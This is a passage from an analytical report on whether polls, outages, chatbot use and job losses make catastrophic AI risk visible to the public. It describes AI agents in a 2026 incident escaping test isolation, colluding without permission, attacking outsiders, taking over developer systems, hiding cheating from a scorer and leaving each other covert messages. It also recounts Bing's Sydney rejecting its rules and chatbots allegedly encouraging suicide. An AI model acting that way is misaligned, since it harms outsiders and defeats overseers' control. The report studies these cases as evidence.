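The elections of 3 November may eventually matter more than any of these steps, because they gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on American polling, AI and new data centres featured in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's approach. However, data centres worry residents for reasons unrelated to rogue agents, such as noise, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The result makes new laws more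 likely, but it doesn't show that voters wanted them because of the Hugging Face incident.

### Did public opinion move?

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans about AI's effect on society since March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent called that effect negative in September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share in the series.

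This increase is weak evidence of any change. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was similar in size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the increase could be chance. The August figure also came after OpenAI had admitted responsibility, so comparing it with September's can show only what may have changed later, not the first reaction to the attack.

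Quinnipiac University provides a better comparison because it asked the same question in March and September, before and after the attack and several weeks of alarming news. In its September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, "little changed" from March. However, someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily life. Opinion was also negative before the attack. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) described a June Pew poll that found overwhelmingly negative views of AI.

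Other polls asked directly about catastrophe, but each provides only one data point. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by Politico and the London firm Public First. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports another by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Quinnipiac asked a similar question in its September poll.

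| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, published in October | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

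These polls could support headlines saying that a third, almost two-thirds or nearly three-quarters of Americans fear extinction. Most of the difference probably comes from the wording. Someone who thinks AI has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone could sensibly tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned and tell ABC News that the risk is not high. The polls agree better on the stronger answers. The 33 percent who saw a high risk are close to the 37 percent who told Politico that it was significant or almost certain.

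The attack also doesn't seem to have made autonomous agents the public's main fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans "worry AI models will act on their own to harm people". But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents. Quinnipiac didn't report an earlier figure for this question, so the attack may have increased the share who chose autonomous agents.

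Americans broadly supported caution, however pollsters phrased the question. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. In Politico's poll, 48 percent preferred pausing development and 31 percent preferred continuing it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent held this view in October. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

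So much else happened in September that these views are hard to attribute to the attack. A researcher left Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 September, the day before Politico began polling, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Meanwhile, Trump was dismissing the warnings and candidates were campaigning. The polls might reflect reactions to experts' fears, party politics or local data centres. About half of Politico's respondents thought the industry leaders believed their own warnings, while 26 percent suspected the warnings were marketing.

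None of these questions measured how AI ranks among the country's most important problems. The campaign offers only indirect evidence. Candidates in close races evidently thought some voters cared about AI, but the candidates may have been responding to anger about data centres. In the ABC News poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, while 50 percent said it was good for them personally. People may worry about a problem they expect to hurt others without basing their vote on it.

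### The November outages

In November many Americans experienced a serious technical failure, and some wrongly blamed an AI attack. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. The next day a communications failure halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. On 16 November some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with online banking, and United Airlines delayed flights because of a separate fault. The next day a software update disrupted the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

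Investigators of the flight stoppage focused on the installation of a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a government radio site in Arkansas. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that the installation overloaded a communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which affected 17 of the 22 regional air traffic centres. Investigators had not established why this happened but had no sign that AI was involved.

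Official comments added to the confusion. On 16 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that he was 98 percent certain the outages were not cyberattacks. He then relayed an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs which write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. He offered no technical evidence, saying only that the idea "kind of makes sense". The Hindustan Times ran the story as *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). The next day Mullin blamed the practice of putting new technology on top of very old computer systems. According to Al-Aqidi's *America's Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (2026), officials told Congress on 18 November that they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that anyone had coordinated an attack.

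AI had an indirect role in some of the failures. AI models had been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations were installing fixes faster than their systems could cope with. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites reports that bankers and NSA officials gave Congress this explanation. Its text describes human engineers breaking old systems with hurried updates, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily imagine an AI attack. eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) has a more accurate headline. The explanation doesn't fit the largest failure, the flight stoppage, because the evidence there pointed to the router.

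"AI caused it" could therefore mean that an AI system attacked the network, that automatic code overwhelmed it, or that AI found a flaw which people repaired badly. Someone who believed the first would want much tighter control of AI agents, while someone who believed the last might want more money for old computers. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that AI probably prevented worse failures by finding the flaws before attackers did. The institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, but its account of the separate causes agrees with the news reports.

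Many people remained suspicious of the outages. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) describes panic buying of generators and emergency supplies in the United States and Britain. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* reports a poll taken after officials had offered explanations, and Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 percent thought the failures were no coincidence. The outages disrupted millions of people's days, while the Hugging Face attack, a real case of AI agents acting without orders, disrupted almost nobody's. The evidence linking the outages to AI was weak or indirect.

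### Incidents on the six tests

The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss as an artificial scenario than a demonstration is, although the agents were taking a test when they escaped. They evaded their isolation, cooperated without permission, attacked outsiders and took over part of their developer's systems, all of which matter for loss of control.

The incident is therefore the best guide to catastrophic danger among the signals discussed so far, though an incomplete one. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, and OpenAI could stop the test runs and quarantine the model once it noticed. METR and Redwood also found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program. The incident shows that a company can lose control of its agents for days without knowing. But a single incident with reduced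 safeguards cannot show whether a more capable system would let the company regain control.

Attribution was unusually clear in July because OpenAI had the transcripts and published its findings. The company also identified some causes, including training that had rewarded complicated forms of cheating. There was no equivalent public record of the November outages. Attribution of AI incidents will probably continue to depend on companies' willingness to investigate themselves, unless governments require them to.

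Incidents are poor measurements for a similar reason. Investigators counted the agents in this attack fairly precisely, but nobody knows how many incidents happen each year or what share of them companies disclose. As with Covid cases, a rising count could just mean that people had looked harder. METR wants companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. With consistent rules, that record might eventually become a series like Farman's ozone readings. The voluntary reporting the task force discussed would still leave gaps in the record.

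The attack was hard to see because it happened inside computers, and it threatened few people directly. OpenAI says it did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Journalists got an easily understood metaphor from the agents' own word, "swarm", but most people had never used Hugging Face and had no reason to fear for their email or bank account.

The attack was an early warning in the sense that nobody died and governments still had time to act. It came late for OpenAI's security staff, though, because the agents had been leaving each other messages since May. People who depend on a company's disclosures will hear about such incidents even later.

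## Does everyday use of chatbots make the danger visible?

Few people had any contact with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but about half of American adults now use a chatbot, and about a quarter use one every day. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, about three in ten said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while about one in ten named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Most people's idea of AI therefore probably comes more from a product that answers questions and drafts emails than from films like *The Terminator*. Using chatbots could teach people how capable and unpredictable AI has become, or it could make AI seem ordinary.

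### ChatGPT as a signal

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users. OpenAI had sold developers access to similar language models since 2020, but now anyone could type a question and judge the answer. NASA's maps had similarly let the public see the ozone loss.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, and no major company paused. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. That November the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged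 that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

ChatGPT probably opened what Kingdon called a policy window, a period when advocates have a chance to get their issue onto the government's agenda. The Future of Life Institute had worked on the dangers of AI since 2014, and it suddenly had an audience. The window then narrowed, and in 2025 the British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

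Public opinion changed sharply over the same period. In Pew Research Center's first survey after ChatGPT's release, on 12–18 December 2022, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (Pew Research Center 2026). By early August 2023, 52 percent were. The polls cannot show whether ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letters or alarming news mattered most. But fewer than a quarter of adults had used ChatGPT when Pew first asked about it in 2023, so most of the people who became worried had probably only heard about it.

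Use has more than doubled since then, but concern has hardly changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern was again at 52 percent in June 2026.

### Five weeks of Sydney

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and early users soon found that it could become hostile or emotional in long conversations. In its hidden instructions, its name was Sydney. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and suggested that he apologise. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Then Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked to it for two hours. The chatbot wrote that it loved him, urged him to leave his wife and said it wanted to be free of its rules. Roose published the conversation and said that he had trouble sleeping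 afterwards.

Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited conversations to five exchanges each, which mostly stopped the outbursts, but no one outside the company learned whether it had fixed their cause. It began relaxing the limit within days. On 8 March it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, so the episode had not driven people away, and the publicity may have helped. Six days later OpenAI released GPT-4, which became the main AI story, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it.

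Sydney's threats were easy to laugh at, as Branwen pointed out. Microsoft's quick repair probably helped attention fade, because it turned a question about whether companies can control AI into a story about a faulty product.

### Dread and familiarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues spent years asking people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they seemed. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people who thought a hazard was uncontrollable usually also thought it could kill many people at once. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic summarised the ratings with two dimensions.

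The first dimension is dread. A hazard scores high if people feel they cannot control it, it could cause a catastrophe, and others have imposed it on them. The second is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk". It covers hazards that are new, poorly understood, impossible to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles scored low on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

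Usefulness can also make a technology seem less risky. In later experiments, Slovic and others found that people who read about a technology's large benefits often rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

The theory predicts that chatbots will seem safe because people choose to use them, can close them at any time, find them useful, and can see many of their mistakes. Catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, could be global, deadly, uncontrollable and hidden. If the people warning about that risk are right, anyone who judges it by their own experience of chatbots will probably fear it too little.

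Slovic also thought that the public's reaction to an accident depends on what people believe it reveals about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear plant can seem like a sign of disaster to come. Sydney made its threats when chatbots were new. If a chatbot made similar threats now, many users would probably see them as something chatbots sometimes do.

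### What users think

Surveys strongly support the first part of this prediction. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes a November 2025 poll of 1,090 Americans and compares respondents by how often they used AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Expect AI to make society better | Expect AI to make society worse | Have some or a lot of trust in AI's information |
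|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 66% | 31% | 80% |
| Weekly | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Occasionally | 30% | 63% | 56% |
| Never | 19% | 65% | 20% |

Gallup's *AI*, a report on a June 2025 survey, found a similar gap. It reported that 71 percent of daily users of generative AI, but 35 percent of people who never used it, called AI just another technological advance that people would learn to use. Most of the rest chose the other answer, that AI was a new kind of threat to humans and society.

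Young people's emotions follow the same pattern. In Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, 60 percent of non-users said AI made them anxious, compared with 28 percent of daily users. According to CleanTechnica's *With wider use the dangers of AI become apparent to more people* (2026), John Protzko, a psychologist who worked on the study, thinks people tend to fear new technologies they don't use.

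Gallup suggested in 2025 that acceptance might follow as more people used AI. This is plausible only if using AI changes people's minds, but people who already distrust AI are also less likely to open a chatbot. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) examines this reverse direction, using people's concern about AI's effects on society to predict how often they use it. Many non-users also have ordinary reasons for staying away. In the Pew survey, six in ten non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy.

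Changes in opinion over time provide a rough test of whether using AI calms people. If 10 percent of Americans went from never using AI to using it daily and adopted the views of NORC's daily users, the share who expected AI to improve society would rise by almost five points. Opinion has instead become more negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who believed AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, although more people considered themselves knowledgeable about AI than in 2024. Other events could have hidden a calming effect, but it was evidently too weak to outweigh them.

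Young adults are the clearest exception to the theory. Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, more than in any other age group, yet they are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. McClain and Park found that the share of this age group that was more concerned than excited rose from 29 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2026. Even among daily users aged 14 to 29 surveyed by Gallup, the share who felt excited fell by 18 percentage points in one year. The share of young people using AI hardly changed that year, so reluctant new users cannot explain much of the fall.

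One explanation that fits Slovic's theory is that using AI feels less voluntary to the young. Gallup found that 52 percent of school students expected to need AI skills for further study. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski, quoted in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), thinks fear of losing entry-level jobs may explain much of young people's anger.

### Small faults and large dangers

Regular use seems to teach people about particular faults. Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six kinds of AI product in the previous week were more hopeful than others about AI in medicine, but more worried about misinformation. But learning about a fault doesn't necessarily change someone's view of the whole technology. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested an extension that showed chatbot users warnings about risks during conversations. Participants became more cautious about individual answers, while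 their overall trust in AI stayed largely the same. The paper also notes that a warning on one answer might make an answer without a warning look more reliable.

These surveys mostly ask about AI in general, and opinions about a catastrophe could differ. YouGov found in December 2025 that 75 percent of British adults were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, while 37 percent never used it. Even if every non-user were concerned, about three-fifths of everyone else would have to be concerned too, so using AI doesn't remove the fear for most people. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 percent of respondents were enthusiastic about chatbots' possible benefits and 70 percent were worried about their risks, so at least 47 percent must have felt both. People can stay worried about AI in general while their daily experience gives them no reason to act on that worry.

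### Two deaths and many lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had let him form an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and had not responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

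The parties settled the case in January 2026, along with four others from New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They did not disclose the terms, and the agreements still needed court approval (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions both the lawsuits and the company's trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

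Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a late-2026 overview of the cases against OpenAI, reports the family's claims and the company's denial but no outcome.

The number of cases is still growing. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have also sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. OpenAI pointed out that the woman in the medication case had used an older version of ChatGPT, a response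 companies also give to researchers' demonstrations.

Character.AI introduced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, and in late 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025.

Lawmakers also acted fairly quickly. In October 2025, 20 months after Sewell's death, California passed a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to give users something like a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software. People harmed by violations can sue. The cases had most of the features that helped earlier accidents lead to policy: identifiable victims and companies, written records of the conversations, and remedies that campaigners had already proposed for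 social media.

### From child safety to catastrophe

People could reasonably connect these deaths to loss of control. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and Microsoft had given a similar explanation for Sydney. If a company cannot ensure that a chatbot responds safely to a distressed teenager, it may also struggle to control a much more capable agent.

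At least one politician, Senator Josh Hawley, has worked on both problems. Garcia testified to Congress in September 2025, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. Hawley chaired that hearing, and a year later he opened the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. But he had criticised technology companies for years, so his work on both problems may show only that they fit his existing concerns.

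The remedies have little in common. Age limits, parental controls and crisis procedures protect children, but a company could adopt all of them and still train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The lawsuits treat chatbots as defective products, which call for repairs or warning labels rather than an international agreement. California passed a separate law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI in the same autumn, but that effort did not begin with the teenagers' deaths. The law followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, before Garcia filed her lawsuit.

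Polls suggest that the two concerns also differ greatly in how many people share them. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 79 percent of Americans were concerned about how technology affects children's development and 41 percent that a technology would end the human race. The question covered all technology, so it is only a rough guide to AI. YouGov (2025) asked about AI specifically and found that the share concerned about human extinction rose from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025. The Raine family had not yet sued, so their case cannot explain the increase. None of these polls shows whether people who learn about the deaths become more worried about catastrophe.

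### How chatbots score on the six tests

Chatbots are the most visible of the candidate signals so far, because anyone can try one. But the public sees the version a company prepared for sale, not agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A polite answer to a question about dinner gives almost no information about how such an agent would behave, so everyday use is a poor guide to catastrophic danger. Sydney was a better guide because users saw it behave in ways its developer had not intended, until Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

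Parents can easily imagine what happened to the Setzer and Raine families, but most adults don't see themselves as at risk. In a survey that Travis M. described on the website Clearer Thinking, 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 percent were more worried about themselves than about society.

It is also hard to measure how often chatbots cause harm, because researchers can't work it out from the number of users or lawsuits. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT helped or made worse. In individual cases, saved conversations make it easy to identify the chatbot, but it is much harder to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death, and a settlement leaves that question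 undecided.

ChatGPT worked well as an early warning. It showed the public what language models could do years before the agent incidents of 2026, and governments responded within a year. But it could surprise people as a new technology only once. Later models have been far more capable than the 2022 version, yet most users experienced them as updates to a product they already knew.

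## Is job loss the threat that people feel personally?

Of all the candidate signals, job loss comes closest to the role of skin cancer in the ozone story, as a threat that people feel personally. Nearly everyone knows somebody who has been out of work, and anyone who depends on a wage can imagine losing it. Most people need a job, so they can't avoid this threat by choosing not to use a chatbot.

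Polls show that most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but far fewer fear for their own. Researchers have found a clear change mainly among people in their early twenties, and disagree about how much of it AI caused. The remedies people favor when they worry about work also differ from those that would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

Some polls ask what AI will do to work in general, and others ask employed people about their own jobs. Headlines often don't distinguish between the two. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026), about a Reuters/Ipsos poll, could describe either kind of poll.

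The difference is large. McClain and Park give Pew's figures on jobs in general, and The Pulse of NH gives those from ABC News. Gallup asks workers about their own jobs in two ways. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports how many are worried about losing their jobs, and *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (LatestLY, 2026) reports how many think they are likely to lose them. The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll covered both jobs in general and respondents' own jobs.

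| Poll | Whose jobs | What respondents said | Share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Everyone's | AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Everyone's | AI will reduce job opportunities | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Everyone's | High risk that AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | Not available |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Their own | Concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% | 21% in April 2025 |
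| Gallup, September 2026 | Their own | Worried that technology could make their job obsolete | 27% | 20% a year before |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Their own | Likely to lose their role to technology within five years | 18% | 15% in 2025 |

Fear of a weaker job market and fear for one's own job are both growing, but only 10 percent of the workers in Quinnipiac's poll were very concerned about their own jobs, and 48 percent were not concerned at all. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at the university, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. Most of them may also be right to expect fewer jobs overall and still feel safe in their own, since nine in ten workers would keep their jobs if AI eliminated one in ten.

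Questions about people's own jobs also leave out anyone without one, including students and unemployed graduates. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent of the youngest adults, those born from 1997 to 2008, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI hurting the economy ranked seventh among Americans' fears in a Chapman University survey, behind world war and general financial collapse. AI replacing people at work ranked lower, though still in the top 25. Many people seem to fear being left out of AI's economic gains more than they fear a specific layoff. In a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 64 percent thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone.

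### A gap among the youngest workers

The most influential evidence of an actual effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford University study of records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and classed the top two groups as exposed.

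They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and it rose by about 4 percent even in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, compares age groups within two exposed occupations, software development and customer service, and finds that employment of older workers held steady or grew.

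The August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. This figure is easy to misread. Of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 would have worked in exposed occupations, based on the 57 percent share for this age group in the Stanford data.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
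| Exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

Exposed occupations have 120 fewer young workers than they would have if they had grown as fast as the others, a gap of 19 percent (120 out of 627). The same table shows that the total number of young workers fell by only 2 percent. A newspaper could accurately report either percentage.

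The 19 percent measures the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown equally without it and AI did not move anyone from one group to the other. Suppose the 43 extra workers in less exposed jobs would all otherwise have found exposed ones. Without AI, the exposed occupations would then have had 550 young workers, so the fall to 507 would be a loss of about 8 percent. The rest of the gap would come from counting the same people as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. This is an extreme case, but some workers have probably shifted this way, since a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer will usually take another job.

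The assumption of equal growth is just as doubtful. Exposed occupations employ more graduates and more people who work from home, so anything that hurt those workers would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 17.9 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The gap fell to 15.2 points when they controlled for remote work, and to 9.1 when they controlled instead for the share of graduates in each occupation. Controlling for remote work, education and interest rates together left a gap of 8.0 points, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

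Adjusting for education removes a false signal if graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so education may be why AI affects these jobs. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring that others attribute to AI. They examined 243 million hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. AI exposure predicted this decline when they considered it alone. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, according to the abstract.

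Remote work could plausibly lead employers to prefer people who already know the work. Junior staff need more supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues, which is harder when everyone is at home, according to The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026). In a working paper, Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

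Timing gives some support to each side. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have started it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position in November 2022 and fell below it only afterward. The 2022 decline might therefore have been the end of a pandemic boom, and the later decline might have had a different cause. Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't easily explain a gap that was still widening in mid-2026, unless employers were slow to change whom they hired.

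The Stanford team's best evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where handing over was common, but not in those where people mostly used Claude as an aid. Remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the data cover only one company's users and were classified by its own model, and a correlation across occupations cannot rule out other causes.

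In their plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible for the gap. AI and remote work could also each be part of the explanation. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split office jobs into separate, written tasks that AI could later take over.

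### The national figures

National employment data show little sign of an AI shock. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent from 4.5 percent a year earlier (The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026)). Weekly first-time claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) adds that the economy gained an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, compared with fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025.

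If AI were pushing large numbers of people out of work, benefit claims would probably be rising. But claims would not show the problem the Stanford team describes, because it comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The Straits Times reports that young Americans have "virtually been locked out" of the labour market even as the overall unemployment rate improves. That rate also fell partly because immigration restrictions and retirements had shrunk the workforce, so a low rate is weaker evidence of strong demand for workers than it used to be.

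AI is also creating jobs. Factories, which cut 113,000 jobs in 2025, added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and construction firms added 95,000. Hindustan Times attributes part of this growth to the building of data centres.

### What worried people want

In the October 2026 poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the workforce. These answers don't show that one concern leads to the other, because respondents rated each goal separately and most also gave high ratings to the environment and economic growth.

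Changes over time suggest that the link between expecting fewer jobs and wanting more AI regulation is fairly weak. Between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting fewer job opportunities rose 14 points, while the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose 5, from 69 to 74 percent. The second figure had less room to rise, and "regulate" could mean anything from rules on hiring software to limits on the most capable models.

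Comparing age groups gives conflicting results. Young adults are the most pessimistic about jobs, so if that pessimism drove support for a slowdown, they should be the most supportive. In YouGov's May poll, under-30s were the least likely to say AI was moving too fast, at 64 percent, compared with 79 percent of people aged 65 and over. But in the October poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, or the difference may come from the pollsters' methods. A better test would compare workers who fear for their jobs with similar workers who do not, and ask both about specific limits on frontier AI.

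Worries about jobs have so far led mostly to policies about work. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. California's legislature twice passed bills to keep a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and the governor vetoed both. In a September 2026 survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76 percent said employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants. Like the child-safety rules for chatbots, these measures do nothing to prevent loss of control.

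If Lambert and Schindler are right, the best remedy may lie outside AI policy. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) recommends that employers redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring, and calls this "a much more manageable problem" than mass displacement by AI.

### Could job fears restrain frontier AI?

People who hope that job loss is this threat can point to how widespread the concern is. In the ABC News poll, majorities in every party, age and income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while only 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. A politician can therefore talk about job loss without appearing to take sides or to believe in science fiction, which may help explain why job themes did best in some tests of campaign messages.

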